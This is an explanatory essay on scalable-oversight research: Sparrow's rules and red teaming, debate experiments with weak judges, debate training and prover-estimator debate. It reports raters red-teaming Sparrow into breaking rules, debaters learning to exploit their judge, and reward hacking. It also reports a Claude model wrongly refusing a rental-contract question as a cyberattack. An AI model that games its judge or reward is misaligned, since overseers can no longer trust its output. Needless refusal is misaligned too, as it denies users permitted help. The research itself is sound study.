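In September 2022, less than three months after the interview, DeepMind published its work on Sparrow, a chatbot for factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), including Irving, combined quoted evidence and red teaming in one system.

Raters judged Sparrow's replies without hearing from an opponent, so it was not a debate system. The paper mentions debate only as something that might help raters in future.

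### Rules, search and ratings

Sparrow started as the language model Chinchilla. The researchers split the goal of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules. One forbids threats, and another financial advice.

Raters then did two jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. They also marked which replies were supported and plausible, as GopherCite's raters had. Data from this job trained a reward model that predicts which reply people prefer. In the second job, each rater received a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. This data trained another reward model, which predicts whether a conversation breaks a given rule.

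Sparrow answers a question like this:

1. It writes four replies without evidence.
2. It writes two search queries, and a program fetches two Google results for each.
3. It writes one more reply based on each of the four results.
4. The reward models score all eight replies, and the user sees the best one, along with the web passage if it used one.

The score in step 4 is

score = p × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

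where p is the estimated chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one, and each f is the estimated chance that it follows one of the n rules. An average reply that certainly follows every rule scores 0.5. Now take a reply that raters like better (p = 0.73) but that has only a 1% chance of following one of the 23 rules. It scores 0.73 × 0.82, or about 0.6, and wins. The formula makes breaking a rule costly, but a popular reply can still get away with it.

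The two reward models also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Sparrow trained on real questions, conversations with raters and hostile questions that Chinchilla had generated. It continued these conversations by generating both the user's and the chatbot's turns.

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer supported and plausible 78% of the time. Chinchilla, with only a written prompt, scored 71% when it could choose among eight replies. Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

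A supported answer can still be false, so the researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, and added that anyone looking for wrong answers could easily find some.

Separate rules made the raters' work more reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule about harm and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Raters were also much more likely to get the model to give financial advice when they had been given the rule against it.

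### Where the good behaviour stopped

The training helped Sparrow follow some rules, but not those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that web pages often gave it convincing support for rule-breaking replies. They had also collected less data on these rules, partly to spare the raters distress.

Some faults show up only across many replies, none of which breaks a rule. A chatbot can avoid saying that women make bad scientists and still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. On one test of social bias, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always choosing them, reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average score on ambiguous questions from 0.05 to 0.10. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow guessing more often when it should have said it didn't know.

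Irving described another gap in 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. As he remembered it, the model was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it on some poetry, and it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving took this as a reason to doubt that good behaviour will carry over to situations unlike those in training.

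The interviewer objected that a much more capable model would surely apply a rule against racism to poems. Irving agreed that models may generalize better as they improve, but thought it unwise to rely on this. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models about his rental contract, and it refused because it misclassified the question as a cyberattack. Two anecdotes can't settle how well models generalize, but the Sparrow story shows that a low rate of rule-breaking applies only to the kind of conversation tested.

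### What the judge can see

Sparrow tested some parts of debate, while other researchers tested debate itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that differences in what the judge could see explain the apparent inconsistency in those researchers' results.

Many early experiments hid a story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. In 2022, short debates of this kind did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer without an opponent. Khan and colleagues found the same with debates between language models in 2024. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story, so part of the benefit had come from showing the judge useful quotes.

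The 2024 comparison of oversight methods by Kenton and colleagues added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole question. Debate still beat consultancy on these problems, but by a smaller margin, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. These problems are a harder test and closer to debate's intended use, because people may have all the evidence about a strong model's work and still not understand it.

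Consultancy was also a weak baseline in some of these studies. The experimenters often told the adviser which answer to defend, so a model might have to argue for something it would never have proposed. Outperforming such an adviser is weaker evidence for debate than outperforming one that defends its own answer.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues removed both problems by letting the judge see everything and not assigning the models answers to defend. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

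The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark. The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all, the judge is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because the judge never catches a wrong solution.

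| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

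The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement in those three pairings came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Wrongful approval is the right error to reduce for training, because it teaches the model to produce more bad work.

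Debate doesn't necessarily help when the debater solves more problems than the judge. In the second row, the debater leads by 13 points and debate has no effect, while in the first it leads by less than 9 and debate helps a lot. Elasky and colleagues found two better predictors of whether debate helps. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. For example, when the critic gives an input on which a program supposedly fails, a useful judge works through the program with that input. The judges in the two failed pairings did much less checking once there was a critic, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead.

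This explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two. The more capable models also did better in general, so the experiment can't fully separate these conditions from overall ability. Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique, written before any back-and-forth, gave the judge nearly all the benefit and took fewer resources. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an efficient way to check code, but less so for the 2018 theory, whose most ambitious claims depend on long exchanges that gradually narrow a dispute. In preliminary trials, letting the judge ask questions didn't significantly help either, so those results also fail to support Irving's 2022 case for a judge who talks.

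### People who start with the wrong belief

In the tests on code and puzzles, a computer could check the answers, and the judges were models. Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar science, with 507 participants across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

One topic was supersonic airliners. A person who thinks they never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s funded exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The judge chose between two such statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

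The 16-point gain calls for some caution, because judges who chose between the two statements by flipping a coin would have improved by almost 9 points, to 50%. The actual judges ended only modestly above that. The judges in the consultancy experiment also started closer to 50%, so they had fewer false beliefs to correct.

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. After the debate about US policy, for instance, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned that supersonic airliners existed should find a commercial flight more likely. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, probably because it was corrected for multiple tests. The experiment therefore provides no statistical evidence of transfer, though the effect may still exist.

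A weighted vote among groups of judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the suggestion that juries could protect debate from individual judges' blind spots. When panels of similar judges discussed the answer, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

Model judges gave mixed results. Without a planted false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Voting and discussion among models didn't significantly help. This fits the findings on code, where a critic helped only judges who checked its claims, because a judge who reads two confident accounts of aviation history has little to check them against.

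### Debate as training

All these experiments used debate to help a judge decide. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, which far fewer studies have tried. Carro and colleagues summarize three. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against themselves. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) provided the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what people wanted.

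The last result is the most relevant to Irving's original hope. But if debaters can learn to exploit a judge, a better score during training doesn't by itself show that their answers have become more honest.

### A reply to obfuscated arguments

None of this solved obfuscated arguments, the long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial answer in 2025, prover-estimator debate. In the earlier game, Bob had to find the false step in Alice's argument. In the new one, he can say how likely each step is:

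1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims that would together establish it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. Alice can argue that an estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with one of the smaller claims, until the judge can check something directly.

In the melting ice cube example, Alice backs a false claim with two assertions, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 50% chance of being true, and Alice can't reliably say which estimate is too low. Two claims at 50% don't prove anything, so her trick no longer works, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

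Long honest arguments are harder. An argument might have 1,024 steps, all of them necessary and each with an independent chance of being wrong. The whole argument has about a 90% chance of holding if each step is 99.99% likely to be right, but only about a 36% chance if each step is 99.9% likely. Bob may not be able to tell these two cases apart, even though they lead to opposite verdicts.

The guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in Bob's estimates. A conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long proof in which any mistake is fatal usually isn't. Barnes and Christiano had already thought that debate might handle arguments that survive a few errors. Under the new protocol, an honest debater can win such a debate without doing much more work than the liar.

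In online discussion of this theory, Irving added that, besides being stable, the argument must be compact and Alice must know the right answers to the claims she makes. Without that last requirement, stability would mean little, because mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, even if Alice could never work it out.

The debaters also need similar ability. Irving thinks that if Bob is much like Alice and can see her reasoning or information, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. Training two copies of one model comes close to this. If Alice is much stronger, she may find arguments that she can handle and Bob can't. A company therefore couldn't simply use an old, trusted model to debate a new one.

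Irving also thought that most experiments since the discovery of obfuscated arguments had been too small or too weak to detect them. If so, the problem could still exist even though recent studies of debate haven't reported it. Irving wanted new datasets and more human experiments designed to look for it.

### Irving's position in 2026

By August 2026 Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had come to take obfuscated arguments more seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier, and that it still had no good solution. He also thought it could affect any form of scalable oversight. A model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when that contrary evidence is decisive.

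Irving said that no current oversight method is certain to work at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical model. Experiments can't settle the question yet, because models that argue back and forth lose accuracy after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. The finding that rebuttals added nothing is consistent with this, although those debates had only two rounds. A more capable model might sustain a long argument, and obfuscation could then become a practical problem for the first time.

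In 2022 Irving was fairly confident that future models would critique themselves. He now believes the leading laboratories have trained models on their own critiques since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, though he said he didn't know this for certain. He expects this training to work on tasks that are somewhat hard to check, but eventually to break down.

He illustrates how it could break down with an example from Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a good player. A model trained to satisfy a weak judge could go wrong in the same way. Developers would probably notice if this made the model less capable, because they couldn't use it for much, but they might not notice that it had become less honest until it had done serious harm.

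Irving thought superintelligence was most likely two to three years away and that developers should already be slowing down, partly because safer training methods may be slower. He said a company could use a method that was two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but that this would be hard in a race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing pessimist about alignment, is even less hopeful. He and Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) later published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, or any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

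Irving told 80,000 Hours that it is worth trying because few people have worked on the theory of alignment and AI can now speed up mathematical research. He also hopes that developers don't have to get a model's goals exactly right, because a model that starts out good enough might help correct the remaining errors as it trains its successors. He said "we're not going to make it" if the goals do have to be exactly right.
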